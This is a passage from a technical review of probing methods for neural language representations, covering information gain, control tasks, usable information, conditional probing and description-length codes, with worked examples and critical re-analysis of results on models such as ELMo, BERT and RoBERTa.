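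The negative gains must be errors, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to limited training data. The estimated gain equals the true gain plus the fastText probe's divergence from the true probabilities, minus the BERT probe's. Leaving aside chance variation in the test set, the BERT probe for Turkish must therefore diverge by at least 0.13 bits. The positive gains contain errors of the same kind, of unknown size. The results therefore don't establish Pimentel and colleagues' claim that BERT encodes at most 12% more information than the baseline. Each estimated gain is the difference between two lower bounds, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

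The two kinds of word-type vectors, fastText and one-hot, show how large these errors can be. If every word type has its own vector, both kinds identify the word and so contain the same information about its tag. Yet in Tamil the probe's cross-entropy was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with one-hot vectors. Almost all of this 1.1-bit gap must come from how well each probe learned from 6,329 words. One reason is that a one-hot vector is useless for a word that does not occur in the training data, while fastText gives such a word a vector close to those of similar words.

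Perfect probes would remove these errors, and the gain would then equal I(T; S | W), the information that the whole sentence S adds about the label T once the word W is known. As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, this quantity is a property of the language, so it would be the same for BERT as for any other contextual representation that preserves the sentence.

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

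Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a way to choose probes, and the information gain can serve the same purpose. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. They apply the decomposition to both, measuring selectivity by cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Let KL be the probe's divergence on the real task and KL_c its divergence on the control. Then

selectivity = I(T; R) + KL_c − KL + constant,

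estimated gain = G + KL_c − KL.

When a researcher compares probes on one representation, I(T; R) and G are fixed, so both criteria depend only on the difference between the two divergences. The KL_c terms come from different controls, but Zhu and Rudzicz show that they depend only on the label distributions and the randomisation if two further conditions hold. The real-task probes must have the same settings, so that their divergences cancel, and the randomisation must be perfect. For a control task, perfect randomisation means that the random labels are independent of the representation.

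Hewitt and Liang's control labels do not meet this condition, because each word type keeps one label and the word type can be recovered from the representation. If the labels were independent of the representation, all reasonably trained probes would get about the same control score, and subtracting it would not change their ranking by ordinary cross-entropy. The proof therefore covers a case where the control no longer measures a probe's ability to memorise. The word-type control functions fail the corresponding condition, since a word's identity gives a lot of information about its real tag.

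The experimental evidence is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked their probe settings by both criteria, using accuracy for selectivity and cross-entropy for the gain. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They nonetheless describe the criteria as agreeing highly, because accuracy and cross-entropy rankings within a single type of control have similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But those are low too, so they mainly show that the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy matters.

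The low values might be partly due to many settings having nearly equal scores, which would make their order mostly chance. The two criteria led to similar advice on probe size and weight decay, but that does not support the stronger claim in Belinkov's review that later work showed the criteria to be "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically".

### Presence and ease of access

Researchers who prefer simple probes can accept the mathematics, because they want to know how easily the property can be read from the representation, and its presence is nearly guaranteed. Alain and Bengio had already taken this view in 2016, when they wrote that neural networks are about "distilling computationally-useful *representations*" and not about information content in the technical sense. Pimentel and colleagues credit Saphra and Lopez with the related argument that a simple probe's success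 reveals something about how the information is arranged, and so whether later parts of a system could readily use it.

Arithmetic makes the difference especially clear. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that if a mathematical question has a unique answer, knowing the question leaves no uncertainty about the answer. A representation that preserves "17 × 23" therefore contains all the information about the answer, 391, even if the network can't multiply and the probe has to do it.

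Pimentel and colleagues largely concede the point. They suggest that a better representation should make its probe easier to learn, and they recommend studying ease of extraction instead of probe size or the amount of information. But they warn that ease is hard to define. The number of layers in a probe, for example, is a poor measure because a perceptron with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

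One definition limits the number of training examples instead of the probe. Pimentel and Cotterell measure the information a learner can extract after training on N labelled examples. They take the cross-entropy of a predictor that uses only the label frequencies in those examples, and subtract the cross-entropy of a probe trained on the same examples. They call the result Bayesian mutual information, because in theory the learner starts with prior beliefs and updates them on the data. It starts at zero, can become negative, and approaches the ordinary mutual information as N grows, provided the learner's possible beliefs include the true probabilities. How quickly it rises indicates how easy the property is to extract.

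Unlike ordinary mutual information, this measure can be higher for a processed representation than for the original sentence. It can also differ between representations that contain equal information. In part-of-speech experiments with up to a whole treebank of examples, it rose much more slowly with added data for fixed random word vectors than for fastText, but the two came close when there was enough data, most clearly in English. In English, information was easier to extract from ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa. In Basque, Marathi and Turkish, multilingual BERT was roughly level with fastText.

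Pimentel and Cotterell object that restricting probes to linear ones is arbitrary, but their own curves still depend on the learner's prior beliefs, which in practice amount to a penalty on large weights, and on which perceptrons they tried. A different penalty could change how fast a curve rises, and perhaps which representation's curve is higher at a given number of examples.

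## Can information be defined by what a limited probe can extract?

Mutual information does not measure how easily information can be extracted, because it places no limit on the predictor. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adds a limit by fixing a set of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and counting only the information that a predictor in this set can extract.

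### The definition

Xu and colleagues call the set of allowed predictors a predictive family, V. Each predictor takes a representation R and returns a probability for every possible label T. H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that the family can reach when it sees R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without R. If no single predictor attains the lowest value, the definition uses the limit that the family can approach. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

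I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

In the first section's example, a probe's estimate of 0.7 bits fell short of the mutual information of 1 bit. If that probe is the best possible linear one, 0.7 bits is exactly the linearly usable information.

The family must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance, which means that a predictor may ignore the representation and always give the same probabilities. A linear probe can do this by setting its weights to zero and using only its constants. The condition ensures that usable information is never negative. For linear probes, H_V(T) equals the label entropy, because the constants can match any label frequencies.

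Ordinary mutual information is the case in which V contains every possible predictor. V then includes the predictor that outputs the true probabilities of T given R. Its cross-entropy is the lowest possible, H(T | R), so H_V(T | R) = H(T | R). Similarly, H_V(T) = H(T), so H_V(T) − H_V(T | R) = I(T; R).

The amount of variance that a linear regression explains is also a special case of usable information. The two are equal when the label is a number and each predictor returns a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of R and whose variance is fixed at a suitable value.

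### An exact example: exclusive-or

The representation in the earlier example has two bits, u and v, which we now assume are independent and fair. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The label has 1 bit of entropy, and an unrestricted family of probes can extract all of it.

A linear probe gives each case a score s = au + bv + c, and gives label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Whatever the weights,

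s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1),

because both sides equal a + b + 2c. The correct label is 0 for the two cases on the left and 1 for the two on the right, so the probe can't raise the total score on one side without raising it equally on the other. Writing ℓ(x) for log₂(1 + eˣ), the expected cross-entropy is

¼ × [ℓ(s(0,0)) + ℓ(s(1,1)) + ℓ(−s(1,0)) + ℓ(−s(0,1))].

The function ℓ is convex, so the average of these four values is at least ℓ of the average input. The four inputs add up to zero, so the cross-entropy is at least ℓ(0), which is 1 bit. A probe with all weights at zero reaches exactly 1 bit. The linearly usable information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

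A linear probe can still reach 75% accuracy on this label, but if it becomes more confident, any reduction in its loss on the three cases it gets right is matched or exceeded by the increase on the fourth. The same representation can therefore look quite different when measured by accuracy than when measured by usable information.

Now suppose the network's next layer adds the product uv, making the vector (u, v, uv). The sum u + v − 2uv equals the label in all four cases. A linear probe can use the score k × (2(u + v − 2uv) − 1), which is k when the label is 1 and −k when it is 0. Its cross-entropy is log₂(1 + e^(−k)), which is about 0.01 bits at k = 5 and approaches zero as k grows. The linearly usable information therefore rises from 0 bits to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

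### Processing can create usable information

Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. A language-processing system with realistic computing limits can learn a lot about the plans from the plain text but almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decryption creates usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully states that the inequality still holds for mutual information, and that processing only makes existing information easier to use.

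They also tested the idea on videos of moving digits. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and an algorithm based on mutual information could not have recovered the order of the frames. With an image-generating network as the predictive family, usable information tended to fall as frames got further apart. This trend was enough to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

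Comparing layers therefore makes sense again, because a deeper layer can contain more information that a linear probe can use. Mao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training, which can increase the usable information about an answer while the mutual information stays about the same.

Each layer of a language model adds information from other words in the sentence to a word's vector, so the mutual information between that vector and the label can rise from layer to layer. When a probe reads only that vector, a higher score at a deeper layer may reflect this added context as well as an arrangement that makes the label easier to extract.

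### What a representation adds to a baseline

A researcher may also want to know how much a representation contributes beyond something simpler, such as the word's context-free embedding. The usual method is to train one probe on the representation R and another on the baseline B, then subtract. If cross-entropy is the measure, the result estimates

I_V(R → T) − I_V(B → T) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | R).

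Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that subtracting a baseline's score from a representation's penalises the representation for lacking what the baseline already supplies. Suppose four tags are equally common. The baseline, the word's embedding, narrows them to two, and the representation contains only the contextual clue that decides between those two. Each provides 1 bit, so subtraction gives zero, although the representation supplies exactly what the embedding lacks.

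Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One receives B followed by a vector of zeros, and the other receives B followed by R. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

In the example, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The conditional value exceeds the subtracted one by H_V(T | R) − H_V(T | B, R), the information about T that the baseline adds to the representation. With an unrestricted family, this amount is zero whenever B can be recovered from R, so Pimentel and colleagues could estimate their information gain by subtraction. A linear probe may be unable to recover B from R, in which case the two methods give different results.

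Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve contextual layers, with each network's own embedding layer as the baseline. They tested for coarse and fine-grained parts of speech, dependency labels, named entities and sentiment, all in English. On coarse parts of speech, ELMo's first contextual layer scored 0.20 bits and its second 0.16 under subtraction, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 under conditional probing. Hewitt and Liang's work on selectivity had reopened the question of whether the first layer makes more part-of-speech information available than the second. It does seem to, but about half of its apparent lead under subtraction came from information already in the embeddings.

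For RoBERTa, the table shows how many bits of uncertainty remained when the probe was given a layer, either alone or together with the embedding layer. Lower values mean more usable information.

| Layer | Part of speech: alone | Part of speech: with embedding | Dependency label: alone | Dependency label: with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.336 | 0.335 | 1.468 | 1.466 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.827 | 0.763 |
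| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.746 | 0.682 |

Probed alone, RoBERTa's later layers seem to lose part-of-speech information, with uncertainty rising by 0.044 bits from the best layer to the last. When the probe also receives the embedding, the rise is only 0.008 bits. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the later layers lose mainly what the embedding already contained and keep the rest. The effect is weaker for dependency labels, where uncertainty rises by 0.119 bits without the embedding and 0.089 bits with it. For named entities and sentiment, adding the embedding hardly changed the trend.

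Some of these differences are close to the size of the estimation error. In theory, adding the embedding can never increase the uncertainty, because a probe can ignore it, but the estimated uncertainty for sentiment at RoBERTa's fourth layer rose from 0.545 to 0.549 bits. For sentiment at ELMo's first layer, the conditional value (0.17 bits) was lower than the subtracted value (0.18 bits), which is impossible for the true quantities.

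Conditional probing also removes only what the chosen family can extract from the baseline. In the exclusive-or example, let the baseline be (u, v) and the representation be the product uv. A linear probe extracts nothing from the baseline and 1 bit from the two together, so conditional probing attributes 1 bit to the representation even though it was computed entirely from the baseline. Similarly, a RoBERTa layer could produce a positive result by rearranging what the embedding contains about a word, without adding any context. So a positive conditional result from linear probes does not prove that the extra information came from the rest of the sentence.

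*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that a conditional gain is also hard to interpret without an upper limit. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies whose true effects differed by an unknown amount. The probe's target was the total precision of the evidence, which depends on that variation. The baseline was each study's reported sampling variance, and the full input also included the reported effects. When Garg changed the test data so that sampling noise dominated, the conditional gain in R² (the share of variance explained) fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

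The gain available from the full input fell slightly more than the score did, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the network's representation captured about 95% of the available gain in both cases. The lower score therefore mostly reflected less informative data rather than a worse representation. This correction depends on a good estimate of the available gain. As Garg notes, an estimate that is too low makes the representation look better than it is.

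### How the amount of data enters

Usable information assumes the best predictor in the family, but a researcher has to find a predictor from a finite dataset. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error when the family is fitted to N examples and evaluated on the same examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true usable information by at most

4ℜ + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

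Here ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family can fit random noise on N examples, and B limits the size of the log-probabilities. A larger family therefore needs more data for the same guarantee. Having such a guarantee is an advantage over mutual information, which is hard to estimate for high-dimensional vectors.

The guarantee is weak for ordinary probes. If B is 5, the second term alone is about 0.18 bits for 50,000 examples at 95% confidence, which is several times the difference between ELMo's layers on parts of speech. A linear probe with unbounded weights can also give labels probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite B applies to it. Testing on held-out data avoids the optimistic bias of testing on the training set, but it can't determine how far the trained probe is from the best one in its family.

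Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave sample efficiency out of the definition. They treat training only as a way to approximate the best predictor, and the number of examples it takes as a separate matter. Pimentel and Cotterell define Bayesian mutual information so that it depends on that number.

Their learner, or agent, starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each model in a set. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule on N labelled examples, d_N, and predicts with the weighted average of its models. If H_θ is the expected cross-entropy of those predictions, the Bayesian mutual information is

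I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

For example, suppose R is a fair bit and the label always equals R. An agent that starts with no preference between the labels estimates each label's probability as (count + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of relevant examples and count is how many of them have that label. Without R, the agent's cross-entropy is 1 bit if it has seen equal numbers of each label. With R, after n examples of each value, it gives the correct label a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2).

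| Examples of each value | Cross-entropy with R | Bayesian mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
| 1 | 0.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 3 | 0.32 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 9 | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

The usable information is 1 bit throughout, because the agent's family of models includes the correct rule. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under certain conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches the usable information for the agent's family as the number of examples grows, even if the family does not include the true probabilities.

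Bayesian mutual information can also reflect a benefit of processing that usable information does not. Suppose a label depends on how far a number lies above its average, and the agent doesn't know the average. Subtracting the average beforehand leaves the agent with less to learn, so it gains more information from the same examples. The usable information stays the same because the predictor family already includes a predictor with the correct average.

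Pimentel and Cotterell plotted learning curves using 50 training set sizes, starting from a single example. For each size, they randomly chose a probe design with zero, one or two hidden layers and trained it on every representation. With a full treebank, the part-of-speech curves had nearly levelled off in English, Basque and Turkish. The dependency-label curves had not, so it is unclear how much information the probes could extract with more data.

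The experiments only approximate the theory. Averaging over all possible perceptrons is impractical, so Pimentel and Cotterell used gradient descent to look for the single most probable setting of the weights. The curves therefore also depend on how well the optimiser worked.

### Which family should the researcher choose?

Under these definitions, a linear probe and a perceptron can score differently without contradicting each other, because they measure different quantities. Probe capacity, previously a source of error, becomes part of the definition of what is measured. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and don't claim that any one family is correct.

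The choice of probe family can change the conclusion. The layer that adds uv creates 1 bit of usable information about the exclusive-or for linear probes, but none for multilayer perceptrons, which could already extract the full bit from u and v. A researcher who used only perceptrons would miss the layer's contribution, and one who used only linear probes might wrongly conclude that the earlier layer lacked the information.

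Xu and colleagues found a practical example of the second mistake in work on fairness. Some methods train representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a particular kind of neural network. On three standard datasets, these methods hid the attribute from the kind of network used in training, but other kinds could still extract it.

The theory also does not show which family of probes matches the network's own later layers. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained linear probes and perceptrons to predict which ingredients a language model would leave out of a recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time on new dishes, while the model was right 87.8% of the time when asked directly. The model's answer draws on more computation than a probe on one layer, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the network can extract information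 that both kinds of probe miss.

A researcher can build a family from a network's later layers by stitching, which feeds one network's representation into the later layers of another through a trained connecting map. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that the resulting increase in loss is a form of conditional usable information, where the family consists of the second network's later layers, with or without an allowed connecting map in front of them. This matches the family to the network, but those layers can only output answers to the original task. Predicting a part of speech requires a new classifier, and the researcher must again choose its capacity and training data.

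## What does description length measure that accuracy misses?

An accuracy score does not reflect how large a probe had to be, or how many examples it needed, to reach that score. Voita and Titov propose a measure that reflects both. They calculate the description length of the labels, which is the number of bits it would take to send all the labels of a probing dataset to someone who already has the representations. A probe shortens the message by predicting the labels, but the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the count has to cover the probe as well.

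### Sending labels with a probe

Suppose a sender has 16 representations and their binary labels, and a receiver has only the representations. Without a probe, the sender needs one bit to transmit each label, or 16 bits in total. In general, this uniform code takes n log₂ K bits for n labels from K classes.

If the sender and receiver had the same trained probe, the sender could use it to save bits. By a standard result in coding theory, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. Sending all n labels therefore takes n times the probe's cross-entropy, plus at most one bit.

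The receiver can't have the trained probe in advance, because training it requires the labels. The simplest solution, a two-part code, sends the probe's weights first and the labels second. This code is far too long for the perceptron that Voita and Titov used on parts of speech, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 2.07 million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 66 million bits, whereas the uniform code sends all 950,028 labels in 5.2 million. Voita and Titov therefore use two shorter codes, which Blier and Ollivier (2018) had applied to image classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*.

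### The variational code

The variational code saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as the labels require. The sender and receiver first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, instead of a single value for each weight. This second distribution is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the others.

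The sender draws a set of weights θ from β. Sending m weights to a precision of ε under the prior costs −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits. But the draw itself uses up −log₂(β(θ)εᵐ) random bits, and the sender can take those from some other message that she wants to send. Once the receiver has the labels, he can repeat the training, work out β and recover the bits of the other message. The net cost of the weights is therefore log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), and ε cancels out. Averaged over β, this is the KL divergence between β and α, so the total length is

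L_var = KL(β‖α) + E_β[−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)],

where hᵢ is a representation and yᵢ its label. The first term is the cost of the weights and the second is the cost of the labels. Training minimises their sum.

For example, let the prior for a weight be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 under β adds 3.3 bits to the message. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, the weight adds only 1.2 bits, and a weight whose distribution equals the prior adds none. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours weights near zero, so training also removes hidden units that do not shorten the message.

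### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure, and the sender transmits the first block of labels with the uniform code. Both then train a probe on that block and arrive at identical weights. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and so on. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the length is

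L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁),

with the sum running from i = 1 to S − 1. Each block serves as test data before it joins the training data.

The next table shows this calculation for 16 binary labels, split into blocks that end at labels 2, 4, 8 and 16. The probabilities are invented, and the probe assigns the same probability to every correct label within a block.

| Labels | Representation A: probability | Representation A: bits | Representation B: probability | Representation B: bits |
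|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.5 (uniform) | 2.0 | 0.5 (uniform) | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Total | | 4.2 | | 9.5 |

In the last two blocks, both probes give every correct label a probability above one half, so both are 100% accurate. Representation B still needs more than twice as many bits, because its probe learned more slowly and remained less confident.

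This code has no separate term for the weights. Voita and Titov estimate one by training a final probe on all the data and subtracting its total loss on the same labels from the online length. If the final probe for A gives each of the 16 correct labels a probability of 0.97, its loss is 0.7 bits, which leaves an estimated 3.5 bits for the probe.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that this difference is, on average, at least the length of the trained weights, provided that the final model fits its training labels well and the weights do not almost uniquely identify those labels. The first condition failed for three of the 99 image classifiers they trained, which fitted so poorly that the difference was negative. They measure the length of the weights relative to the distribution of weights that training would produce on the same inputs. The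 variational code instead uses a prior fixed in advance, so the two estimates of a probe's length are different quantities.

### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, which gives each word type a random tag. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word vectors. Lengths are in kilobits (kbits). The uniform code would need about 5,100 kbits.

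| Layer | Real tags: accuracy | Real tags: variational | Real tags: online | Control: accuracy | Control: variational | Control: online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 163 | 173 | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 85 | 96 | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 103 | 115 | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take over 60% more bits to send. Voita and Titov conclude that description length distinguishes the two tasks correctly where accuracy does not.

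How Hewitt and Liang constructed the control task explains much of this success. No code can compress random choices, so on average the message must contain at least the entropy of one random tag per word type. For example, 40,000 word types at 4 bits per tag would require at least 160 kbits. This minimum is the same for every representation, including one from an untrained network. The shorter code for real tags therefore shows that they are more regular than random tags, which would be true whatever ELMo had learned.

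Comparing the same labels across layers is more informative about ELMo. The description length of the real tags roughly halves from layer 0 to layer 1, and both codes are shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2. Selectivity ranked layer 2 above layer 1, but it also rises when the vectors identify the word less clearly. The control-task codes get longer at each layer, which suggests that the vectors do identify the word less clearly at higher layers.

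The variational code also shows how large a probe each task requires. Every probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. At layer 1, training on the real tags pruned the probe to 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, or about 40,000 weights. Training on the control task left 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 weights. Accuracy was 97.7% on the real tags and 92.2% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang had searched for suitable probe sizes by hand, whereas here training determined the sizes.

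Voita and Titov repeated the comparison using ten perceptrons with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of the ten settings, but the control task always had the longer code. The online code for real tags at layer 1 stayed between 87 and 96 kbits.

The control-task codes were much less stable. At layer 1, the online code grew from 477 kbits with the largest one-layer probe to 790 kbits with the smallest, because a small probe can't store as many arbitrary labels and its mistakes lengthen the code. The control code was between five and nine times as long as the real one, depending on the probe. A researcher who used that ratio as a new selectivity measure would again have to choose a probe size. None of the ten settings used a linear probe.

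When the default probe was trained from five random initializations, its online code for the real tags was clearly shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2 every time, but its accuracy did not rank the two layers consistently.

### Trained and random weights

In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. They used seven tasks in which the probe receives only the vectors for one or two marked spans of text. The table gives layer 1 results for five of these tasks. The coreference task is to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

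| Task | Accuracy: trained | Accuracy: random | Variational: trained | Variational: random | Online: trained | Online: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 209 | 273 | 192 | 294 |
| Phrase type | 86.4% | 77.6% | 603 | 877 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependency label | 94.0% | 90.3% | 80 | 103 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entity | 95.0% | 93.5% | 27 | 34 | 27 | 35 |
| Coreference | 92.9% | 90.7% | 50.3 | 54.5 | 51 | 65 |

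The random network has the longer code in every row, which Voita and Titov present as a difference that accuracy hides. But accuracies near 100% can look similar even when the error rates differ by a large factor. On parts of speech, the random network's error rate is almost double the trained network's (4.3% against 2.2%), while its variational code is only 31% longer. At layer 1, the error rates differ by a larger factor than the variational codes in all seven tasks. The online codes differ by a larger factor than the error rates in two of the tasks (phrase type and the classification of relations between nouns).

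Voita and Titov also state that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. At layer 1, this is true if the gain is measured as the increase in compression ratio (the uniform length divided by the online length), but not if it is measured as the reduction in variational code length on parts of speech. The context-free vectors need 483 kbits, the random layer 273 and the trained layer 209, so the random layer saves about three quarters as much as the trained one.

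In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) argue that researchers may not need description length on large edge probing datasets. They found that many test items also occur in the training data, always with the same label, so a probe can get them right by memorising. After removing those items, they compared BERT with a copy with random weights. A linear probe for parts of speech was 81.6% accurate on BERT and 17.4% accurate on the random copy. For named entities, the figures were 88.0% and 35.8%.

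Cleaning the test data is easy and sensible, but this result does not show that it would replace description length in Voita and Titov's comparison. Ray Choudhury and Kalra count 98% of the part-of-speech test words as solvable by memorising, so the cleaned test set is small and unusual. Their random BERT also had random word vectors, whereas the random ELMo kept its trained ones. The drops they report imply that, even before the cleaning, a perceptron scored about 97% on BERT and 80% on the random copy. On the cleaned Penn Treebank data, a linear probe still predicted whether two words are grammatically linked about equally well from trained and random networks.

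Ray Choudhury and Kalra also object on theoretical grounds that, for simple models and large datasets, describing a model with p parameters takes about (p/2) log n bits, where n is the number of labels. This length does not depend on the representation, so two representations would differ only in how well the probe fits, which its ordinary loss already measures. But for a linear part-of-speech probe with 46,080 weights and 950,028 labels, the formula gives about 457,000 bits. Voita and Titov's entire message at layer 1 was less than a fifth as long, even though their probe was much larger, so the approximation is probably far from valid at this size. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their paper is not a general criticism of the method.

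### Do the two codes agree?

The variational and online codes agree on the main part-of-speech results but not everywhere, although Voita and Titov report that they agree and take this as a sign that both are reliable. For coreference at layer 2, the variational code is shorter for the random network (54.3 kbits, against 56.8 for the trained one), while the online code is shorter for the trained network (55 kbits, against 65 for the random one).

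The variational and online codes also rank ELMo's layers 1 and 2 differently on two of the seven tasks. For named entities, layer 1 has the shorter variational code (27 against 30) but the longer online code (27 against 26). The same is true for relations between nouns, where layer 1 has a variational code of 8.0 against 8.4 and an online code of 8.8 against 8.6. These differences are small, but the online codes contradict Voita and Titov's statement that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 for all tasks.

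The coreference result may come from a poorly fitted variational probe. On the trained network's second layer, that probe's accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 92.2% for an ordinary probe. On the random network, both kinds scored about 90.4%. A poor fit can lengthen the variational code because the exact best β usually can't be computed. Blier and Ollivier explain that the code exceeds the ideal Bayesian code by the divergence between the β that training finds and the exact one.

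Both codes can transmit the labels, so the minimum description length is at most the length of the shorter one. The coreference labels therefore take at most 55 kbits with the trained layer and at most 54.3 kbits with the random one. These bounds are nearly equal, and even a large gap between two upper bounds would not show which minimum description length is smaller.

Blier and Ollivier found far larger disagreements between the variational and online codes on images. Their best variational code needed 22.2 kbits to send the labels of the handwritten digits in MNIST, while their best online code needed 4.1 kbits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the lengths were 89.0 and 45.3 kbits. Voita and Titov suggest that the variational method used in that study caused the gap. This is plausible, but it means that agreement between the codes depends on the variational method. In theory, the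 online, two-part and Bayesian codes become equivalent as the data grow, but Blier and Ollivier say that neural networks usually violate the assumptions this requires.

### The size of the dataset

The online description length is roughly the area under the curve of loss against number of training examples, up to the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that the ranking of two representations can therefore depend on the dataset's size.

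They give an example with strings of d bits, where the label says whether a fixed but unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the label itself, with occasional errors. The other is the raw string. Suppose d is 100 and the first representation is wrong 10% of the time. Once the probe has learned this error rate, each label takes 0.47 bits on average to encode with the first representation, however many examples there are. With the raw string, a probe that knows the form of the rule needs one bit for each label that it can't work out from earlier examples. This happens at most 100 times, and the other labels need no bits.

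With 150 labels, the message is about 70 bits long for the corrupted label and about 100 for the raw string. With 1,000 labels, the lengths are about 469 and 100. The raw string's message becomes the shorter one at about 213 labels. Its accuracy is already higher soon after 100 labels, because accuracy does not count the bits added by earlier mistakes.

Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal on ELMo, using Voita and Titov's code and probe. With 461 labelled words, layer 0 had the shortest online code, at 885 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 words, layer 1 had the shortest code, at 52,649 nats, followed by layer 2 at 65,469 and layer 0 at 92,403.

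If even the best probe leaves some uncertainty about the label, the description length grows without limit as the dataset grows, and the part due to learning the probe becomes a shrinking share of the total. The length per label then approaches the loss of the best probe that the training procedure can find, so description length comes close to measuring usable information when the dataset is very large.

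Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that fix a target loss, ε, instead of a dataset size. If L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples, the surplus description length is

Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

summed over all i. It counts only the bits above the target, so it stops growing once the probe reaches ε. The other measure, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of examples at which L(i) is at most ε.

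In the example with 16 labels, let the target be 0.1 bits per label. The losses for representation A are 1, 0.51, 0.15 and 0.07 bits per label in successive blocks, so its surplus is 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.41 + 4 × 0.05, or about 2.8 bits, and the probe first meets the target after 8 examples. The probe on representation B never meets the target. Its surplus is 7.9 bits so far and would rise with more data, so the researcher can report only that the surplus is above 7.9 bits and the sample complexity is above 8 examples.

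With 461 words, no ELMo layer reached the target of 0.1 nats, so both measures gave only lower bounds. With the larger dataset, layer 1 needed about 238,000 words and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 still didn't reach the target. The published surpluses of 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2 seem too low. The surplus can't be less than the online length minus ε times the number of labels, and that bound is about 5,200 nats for layer 1 and 18,000 for layer 2. The order of the layers is the same either way.

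These measures require choosing ε instead of a dataset size. A representation that supports quick but imperfect learning can rank first under a loose target but may never meet a strict one. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. This makes the choice explicit, and researchers who use the same target can compare their results. The measures can also show when there is too little data to rank any representations.

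### Other choices that affect the length

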